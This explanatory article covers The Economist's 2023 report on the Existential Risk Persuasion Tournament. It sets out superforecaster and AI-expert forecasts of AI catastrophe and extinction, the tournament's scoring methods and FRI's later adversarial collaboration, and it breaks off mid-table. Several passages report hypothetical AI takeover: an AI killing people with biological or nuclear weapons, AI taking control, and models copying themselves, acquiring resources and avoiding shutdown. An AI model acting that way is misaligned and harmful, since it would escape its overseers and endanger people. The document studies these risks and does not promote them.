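# The Economist's 2023 report on why superforecasters and AI experts disagree about extinction risk

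## What The Economist reported and how the forecasts were made

The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* (2023) reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts on artificial intelligence (AI) estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about two years. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the tournament from June to October 2022 and released its own report on the results on 10 July 2023, the day the article appeared. The economist Ezra Karger runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

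Most earlier estimates of such risks came from individuals. The best known were by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) gave a one in ten chance that AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential within about a century. Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in 2021 because they could find no systematic survey of such risks. Karger explained in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), that the existing literature also used "AI risk" to mean anything from public annoyance to human extinction, which made its figures hard to compare.

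In print the article ran under the headline "Bringing down the curtain". It began with Enrico Fermi, one of the physicists behind the first nuclear bomb. Just before the 1945 test in New Mexico, he offered colleagues a wager on whether the blast would set the atmosphere on fire and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, had already calculated that such a fire was almost certainly impossible. The article then turned to May 2023, when prominent figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison is limited because the forecasters of 2022 had no equivalent of Bethe's physics for calculating the risk from AI.

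The article gave four figures, which the policy news site Digital Watch reproduces in *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of the century at 2.1%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For extinction, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10% of humanity, or about 800m people, within five years. The Economist noted that the second world war killed about 3% of a world population of 2bn. Extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000, so a few people could survive in a remote place.

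### What the superforecasters' record covers

The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier research. His Good Judgment Project competed in forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community's research agency. Its members gave probabilities for questions such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether protests would break out in a given country. Those who were most accurate over a year or two were called superforecasters.

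According to figures from Tetlock in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, and the project beat a market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25% or 30%. These percentages seem to refer to Brier scores, where lower is better. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores 0.04, and one who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

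None of this tested anyone's forecasts for 2100. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, found only limited evidence that superforecasters are also accurate on technical subjects such as AI, on long-range questions, or on events unlike those of the past.

### From applications to final forecasts

To find experts, FRI wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, and asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted them by publication record and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. FRI chose more AI specialists than climate specialists because more of the questions concerned AI. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, since the experts were those willing to spend four months on the exercise and do not represent AI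 researchers in general. FRI approached superforecasters personally and through their shared forum.

In the end 169 people took part. Another write-up, by Bridget Williams with FRI, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's post reverses the two numbers, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.

Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. FRI spent about six months on definitions, and Karger mentions three pages defining an AI-caused catastrophe.

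The work then went through four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Next they joined teams of either superforecasters or experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged these into mixed teams, where the two sides argued on an online platform. Finally, each team reviewed other teams' forecasts, and its members could update their own once more. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022.

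Participants gave written reasons for their forecasts at every stage, and Karger estimates that they produced more than five million words. Each team, whether mixed or made up of one kind of participant, also kept a shared wiki with the strongest argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower figures, and the main points of disagreement. To reward persuasion, FRI paid cash prizes to the participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations most useful.

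FRI also rewarded accuracy, at least on questions that would be resolved in the near term. It set aside part of its grant for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, and calculated them with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, is one such rule. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

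### Reciprocal scoring

A bonus that depends on what happens by 2100 is useless as an incentive because few participants will be alive to collect it, and nobody could collect a bonus for correctly predicting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field where the stakes are extreme, feedback on accuracy is slow, and good early indicators are hard to find. To address this, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

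Suppose Ruth and Paul are both forecasting how likely some disaster is by 2100. Ruth records her own estimate of 4%, then must predict the median answer of a group of superforecasters whose answers she cannot see. She guesses 2%, and Paul guesses that the median will be 8%. It turns out to be 3%. Ruth is off by one percentage point and Paul by five, so their squared errors are 1 and 25, and Ruth gets the larger prize, which the organisers can pay the same month.

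In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain how asking forecasters to predict other people's answers can produce useful forecasts of the disaster itself. If the others have strong track records and are likely to do careful work, the best way to predict their answer is to do the careful work oneself. The paper also gives an example of how this can fail. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize, so the rule by itself rewards shared laziness as well as shared effort.

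Two assumptions rule out the lazy outcomes. Bob and Charlie must know that at least one participant always does the full work, and everyone must expect that people who do the full work will arrive at the same answer. Then 500 million is the only number worth submitting. Other weaknesses remain, though Karger and colleagues think good design can reduce them. For example, a forecaster might withhold private information, believing that the other side lacks it. But if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

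Some experimental evidence supports the method. The researchers randomly assigned about 1,500 members of the public to three groups. One had no incentive for accuracy, one earned money under a proper scoring rule, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The last two were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. But the researchers used short-run questions whose answers they could check, so the experiment cannot show that the method works for questions about the end of the century. The second assumption also looks doubtful for AI risk, because careful people do not arrive at the same answer about it.

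The XPT partly avoided that problem by asking participants, on each long-run question, for their own forecast and then for predictions of the superforecasters' and experts' answers. Only these predictions counted towards the reciprocal score. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI's report mainly presents participants' own beliefs, which did not affect any payments for accuracy. The 3% and 0.38% figures come from these beliefs.

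### The forecasts

The table gives the medians for AI at the end of the tournament, as Hadshar reports them.

| AI risk | Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

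The experts' median forecast for extinction is about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. In percentage points, the gap grows from 0.02 to 1.07 to 2.62. Which measure matters depends on how the forecasts are used. Someone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the damage it would do will get an expected loss eight times as large from the experts' figure for 2100. Someone who wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe under 5%, an example Karger gives, would find that the superforecasters' estimate of about 2% is already below that limit, while the experts' 12% is far above it.

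The ratio of 200 deserves the least weight because it compares one in a million with one in 5,000, and most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%. The timing of the risk is more informative. The figures are cumulative, which implies that superforecasters placed about nine-tenths of the century's extinction risk from AI after 2050, while the experts placed a little under two-thirds of it there.

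Participants who did well on reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). But a high score may reflect familiarity with other forecasters as much as judgement. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

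The disagreement about AI was unusual compared with those about other risks. The next table compares the median AI forecasts for 2100 with those for nuclear weapons, from the Forecasting Research Institute, and with the totals for all causes, from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The expert figures come from AI specialists for AI, 13 nuclear specialists for nuclear weapons, and experts from all the fields for the totals.

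| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 | 4 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |

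For catastrophe, the gap between specialists' and superforecasters' estimates stood out for AI, both as a ratio and in percentage points. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, while the AI specialists' estimate for AI was higher than the nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear weapons. For extinction, AI stood out only in percentage points, because the nuclear specialists' estimate exceeded the superforecasters' by nearly the same factor as the AI specialists' did. Experts and superforecasters agreed on extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, which both groups put at about 0.004%.

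The totals of 6% and 1% are forecasts of extinction from all causes, and are easy to confuse with the figures for AI. Karger gives them as the AI forecasts in one passage of the 2024 interview, but describes them correctly elsewhere in it.

### What the discussion changed

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and found their quality uneven. In some, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and neither changed their forecast. In others, one participant pointed out a fact that another had missed, and the second updated their forecast.

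AI extinction by 2100 was one of the few questions on which forecasts visibly moved. In the private first stage, the median was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, it was 3% and 0.38%. That roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12. The change is statistically significant by a conventional test, but Karger distrusts the test because it treats participants as independent when they had spent months talking to one another. A commenter on FRI's announcement cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, so the shift in the experts' median could partly reflect who stayed. Karger thinks those who left would probably not have changed their views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version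 of the study, concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

The two groups agreed much more about what to do with extra resources. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an additional $10,000 among the risks, and how they would assign the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. FRI also asked how they would distribute $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. AI again came first, except in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the margin, while still thinking that nuclear risk should receive more money overall.

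## Explanations of the gap and the objections to them

The Economist attributed the gap to differences in the forecasters' reasoning. According to Digital Watch's summary, superforecasters accepted that AI could make other threats worse but were less certain about the dangers of AI itself. The two groups also disagreed about how society would respond to AI and about the limits of human intelligence in dealing with risks. Karger gave a fuller account to Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024, fourteen months after the article. He said that the discussion of AI centred on how fast the technology would progress, whether developers could align it with human values, and whether people would choose to use risky systems. Research assistants identified these themes in the millions of words that participants wrote, so Karger's account depends partly on how the assistants interpreted the text.

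### The arguments in the tournament

Hadshar condenses the teams' written summaries. Some of the arguments were about timing. Forecasters with low estimates doubted that scaling laws, the regular improvements in models trained with more computing power and data, would hold. They also pointed to the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI. Those with high estimates replied that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected.

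The two groups gave fairly close dates for advanced AI but differed far more about economic growth. The median AI expert expected an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one in 2060. AI experts expected an AI system to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks the difference over growth may help explain the disagreement about risk, since someone can expect very capable AI and still think that society will absorb it gradually and under regulation.

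Forecasters also argued about whether AI could physically kill everyone. Those with high estimates mentioned biological and nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains, and new technologies, and noted that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Others answered that the logistics would be extremely hard and that people would defend themselves. They added that millions of people live in remote places, where an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them.

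This last argument probably accounts for little of the gap. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, which is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. Those figures differ by a factor of 1.4, whereas the estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 5.6, so the groups disagreed mostly about how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of humanity.

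Much of that disagreement was about what people would do. Forecasters with low estimates expected governments to regulate AI successfully, and thought the danger of handing critical systems over to it would be too obvious for anyone to do so. They also expected AI to help with safety research. Those with high estimates thought the efficiency gains would be too tempting to refuse and that safety research was falling behind. They also thought developers might get only a few attempts at aligning AI if progress came suddenly.

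### How much depends on timing

A survey after the tournament helps to separate disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive from disagreement about what it will do. FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070 and to estimate the chance of human extinction. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. FRI also asked about "transformative AI", which it defined by a year in which world output exceeds the previous record by more than 15%. The table shows the median answers from 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts.

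| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Under this assumption, the experts' figure for 2100 was still six times the superforecasters', and the gap grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. If the groups had disagreed mainly about when AGI would arrive, their estimates should have moved closer together. Timing may explain a little more than this comparison suggests. An expert who imagines AGI in 2045 and a superforecaster who imagines it in 2065 both satisfy the assumption, but the expert's scenario leaves 20 more years for something to go wrong before 2100.

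The ratio fell further when FRI asked about transformative AI, and further still when it moved the deadline to 2200. Some superforecasters therefore seem to have doubted that a disaster would happen this century more than they doubted that one could happen at all. The figures are rough because the survey did not define extinction and included so few experts that a handful of answers could shift the median.

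### Who took part

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruist meetup, according to passages from the Forecasting Research Institute's report that a commenter quoted under the institute's announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. The 42% figure covers experts in every field and does not show whether the meetups made people more worried or worried people were more likely to attend.

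Another commenter noted that experts dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters. The commenter argued that spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for superforecasters but strange for experts, so the experts who signed up may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity this century. The commenter suggested checking this by giving participants personality tests.

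Selection could also have made the gap look narrower than it is. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have stayed away because they were too busy trying to reduce the dangers. Three superforecasters told him that they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong and expected not to enjoy taking part. If many people stayed away for these reasons, the tournament was missing the most worried experts and the least worried superforecasters, but three refusals are too few to establish that. Karger is less concerned about selection among the experts because their estimates resemble those in earlier surveys, although those surveys may have attracted the same kind of volunteer.

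The forecasts for nuclear weapons also count against explaining the gap simply by effective altruism. The movement's members usually rank nuclear war well below AI as a threat to human survival, and Ord put the nuclear risk at 0.1% over about a century. The tournament's nuclear specialists put the risk of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, even though extinction is a narrower outcome than the one Ord estimated.

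### Percentages and odds

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public and found that their answers depended heavily on how it asked the question. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. FRI then showed the same people the odds of eight or ten events, including very unlikely ones, and asked them to answer in odds. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI, 750,000 and 600,000 times lower. Because FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the survey cannot separate their effects.

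Neither set of answers is clearly better. When FRI removed its lowest example, several respondents chose the lowest that remained, so they may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. But examples can also improve estimates. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She first said less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000.

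FRI had not tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be huge, and gave a hypothetical example in which superforecasters' estimates fell a thousandfold and experts' fell ten-thousandfold. That would put superforecasters at about 0.0004% and experts at about 0.0003%, nearly closing the gap. Both groups answered in the same format, so the format can explain the gap only if it affected experts much more than superforecasters.

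### The quality of the debate

The blogger Scott Alexander objected in July 2023 that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about extinction risk from AI before. He doubted that even a clever person could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing many other questions. He also wondered how many of the "AI experts" worked in areas with little bearing on the question, such as robot arms.

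Several participants said in comments on FRI's announcement that they found the process frustrating. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. This person had a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, and many of their notes seemed hasty. Another had never seen a slow written exchange change anyone's mind on such a complex subject, and wanted to set up calls instead. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

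Karger accepts part of this criticism. He now thinks FRI asked too many questions and should have given the debates more structure, for example by getting two people who disagreed to talk on a call. He also points out that critics can say of any study that its participants should have thought for longer, and that this one got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of the same risks. A study in which participants discussed only AI, described in FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, provides stronger evidence.

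### General outlook and motivated reasoning

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Some people may be more pessimistic than others. Karger also suggests that they may disagree about how fragile the world is, or that some expect AI to increase the danger from pathogens and nuclear weapons. He does not think the data can distinguish excessive pessimism from a correct belief that the risks are connected. The experts agreed with superforecasters about asteroids and other natural causes, for which there are historical frequencies, so they did not exaggerate every danger.

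Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why four months of argument changed so little. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, whereas ideal reasoners would have revised their probabilities to match the evidence. Participants may have done this more freely on long-run questions because they would not face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

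The first of these findings may have another explanation. Karger observed in the interview that exponential growth can look almost flat in its early years. Someone who sincerely expects a disaster in 2070 therefore has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. Overestimating other people's forecasts is harder to explain this way, though people of all opinions tend to assume that others think as they do. The search for confirming evidence could equally have kept superforecasters at their low estimates, because they faced no early correction either.

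The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, evaluated FRI's original report in 2024. It later used an AI model to compare the journal version with its reviewers' suggestions. According to this comparison, the journal version left out several major suggestions, including more statistical inference, but The Unjournal acknowledged that the reviewers or the model might have been mistaken.

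### Whether skill at predicting others favours the lower figures

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of both AI catastrophe and AI extinction. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who score well on this measure are also more accurate on short-run questions. If the same is true of long-run questions, the lower figures deserve more weight.

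There are good reasons for doubt besides the very small number of experts and the superforecasters' familiarity with one another. The scoring may have automatically favoured experts with low estimates. An expert who has a low estimate and assumes their own view is typical will predict that other people's estimates are low too, and so will be close to the superforecasters' median whether or not that median is right. The journal paper's finding that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts fits this account. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the resolved questions for *What did forecasters get right and wrong* and found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so short-run accuracy supports neither side.

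Some skilled forecasters outside the tournament disagreed with the superforecasters. A commenter on FRI's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group, and the forecasting site Metaculus had both done very well in Alexander's annual contests, and that both gave higher figures for AI risk than the average superforecaster. Samotsvety also expected AGI sooner. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* records that Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI existed. These are different questions, and Samotsvety answered in January 2023, almost three months after the tournament closed. A commenter under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* accepted that the forecasts are hard to compare but thought the difference was too large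 to come from wording alone, and guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and had more technical expertise.

### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on either group's figures. They call the tournament the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, but argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that its results are guesses. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no established theory from which to calculate its probability. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative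 models behind the forecasters' views of what powerful AI would do. They do not object to such forecasting as research, but they argue that governments must justify restrictive rules to citizens, such as limits on the open release of AI models, and that guesses are not an adequate justification.

They also argue that a good track record would not help, because ordinary scoring hardly detects exaggerated small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, or a hundred million under a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

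These numbers depend heavily on the design of the test. If both forecasters answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. A test built around rare events is therefore feasible, and Karger described early work on one, led by Pavel Atanasov. But distinguishing a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance would take far more questions, and skill at estimating deaths from lightning may not carry over to an event that has never happened. Long time horizons are also a problem. In a 2015 master class for the website Edge, Tetlock said that hardly anyone in his earlier tournaments could do much better than chance on questions looking about five years ahead.

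In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) questions the usefulness of such forecasts more than their accuracy. He doubts that swapping estimates of the probability of doom is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulating AI. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They had not considered whether that power would go into mainframes or into laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped them decide what to build.

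Two years before Harford's column, Karger defended the figures by arguing that people who debate policy already rely on forecasts without stating them. Participants in a hearing on AI risk assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they seldom say how large they think it is. Published numbers give them something definite to disagree with. He compares the tournament to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. Forecasters can use monthly inflation figures to correct those forecasts, but they will have nothing similar for correcting a forecast for 2100.

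Karger recommends that policymakers work through a decision with each group's estimate in turn, rather than choosing one or settling on a figure between them, since the true risk could lie outside both groups' estimates. If the decision is the same at 0.38% and at 3%, the disagreement does not matter for that purpose. The economist Matt Clancy tried this in a study of whether faster scientific progress is worth its risks, and his results depended considerably on whose forecasts he used.

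## The 2023 study that brought the two sides together

In April and May 2023, shortly before The Economist's article appeared, FRI ran a smaller study on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them. FRI designed it partly to test the complaint that XPT participants had not engaged deeply enough with one another's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants, who spent eight weeks on the question.

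FRI drew the sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, from the XPT. Most had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and they had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. For the other side, FRI looked for people likely to put the risk above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the subject. This was a sensible way to find people who could argue the case well, but the concerned group does not represent AI researchers in general. Because FRI chose all 22 people for their disagreement, the study cannot show how common either view is. It is more useful for learning what the two sides disagreed about and whether arguing changed their minds.

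The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The study was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern would persuade sceptics than of whether the case for scepticism would persuade the concerned.

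### How far the forecasts moved

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The XPT instead counted any fall below 5,000 people as extinction, even if the population later recovered, and did not count a collapse that left 500,000 people permanently. The forecasts below are therefore not directly comparable with the XPT's 3% and 0.38%.

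| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end of the study, the least worried member of the concerned group gave a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly, while their mean fell. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

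Much of that fall had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six cited government regulation or the growing attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. One of them lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because of the public statement on extinction risk that The Economist also mentioned. Another had learned that modern humans' arrival killed off fewer related species than they had assumed. Only one of the six clearly credited the project's discussions, which had persuaded them that AI was more likely than they had thought to take control without humanity soon dying out.

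A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the study thought the focus on extinction could be misleading. The commenter broadly agreed with the concerned group about extremely bad outcomes but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. FRI had also asked about a less extreme event, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. As in the XPT, the groups were still far apart, with a median of 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics.

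### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, the first being that participants had not engaged enough with each other's arguments. After the project, they asked everyone to name the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' summaries of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both groups mentioned the difficulty of killing everyone, the many steps extinction would require and the lack of real-world evidence. The sceptics could likewise explain why the concerned participants thought alignment was hard and expected commercial pressure to make developers careless.

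This counts against the idea that the sceptics had not heard the arguments. It is weaker evidence that each side fully understood the other, since someone can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. Three of the concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on both sides still thought the other group misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement "moderate" in their main discussion and "strong" in their conclusion, but "moderate" fits better.

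Adversarial collaborations also commonly leave people's views largely intact. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Cruxes and the value of information

The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events by 2030 might settle much of the argument. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the larger risk. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and four for forecasts of about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and the risk of existential catastrophe if the answer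 were yes. The researchers then calculated the risk estimate that a no would imply.

Value of information measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average is still 25%:

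0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

A participant whose probabilities are consistent can't expect the answer to raise or lower their estimate on average. If they expected it to lower the estimate, they should lower it now. The question is valuable because the answer will move the estimate, even though the participant can't predict in which direction.

To compare questions, the researchers used the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose the answer is yes and the participant now believes 6.2%. By their own new belief, replacing the old forecast of 25% improves their expected score by

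0.062 × ln(0.062/0.25) + 0.938 × ln(0.938/0.75) ≈ 0.123

The same calculation for a "no" answer gives about 0.006. Weighting the yes and no results by 20% and 80% gives a value of information of about 0.029. Finding out for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe would be worth about 0.562, so the question provides about 5% of that value. This was typical of each concerned participant's best question. The median for each sceptic's best question was nearly 10%, though sceptics had much less uncertainty to resolve.

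The two groups found different questions informative. Sceptics would learn most from whether the median superforecaster had raised their estimate of extinction risk to at least 5% by 2030. Among questions about events by 2030, the concerned group would learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their estimates. A yes would lower the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 6% but would not change the median sceptic's estimate.

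Some widely discussed developments hardly mattered to either group. The median participant on each side would learn nothing from whether US economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, or whether the US government required testing of AI systems before release. Participants also expected to learn little from whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture or another famous mathematics problem unsolved in 2023. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics did not always expect slower progress.

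### Why the best shared crux would narrow the gap so little

The question most likely to bring the groups together was about an AI system's ability to escape human control. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. This was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, counting both the quick and the longer version of the question. The runner-up was the best for only seven pairs.

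The table shows the forecasts of the pair for whom the question had the median effect. Rosenberg and colleagues call them Blake and Yael to protect their identities.

| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

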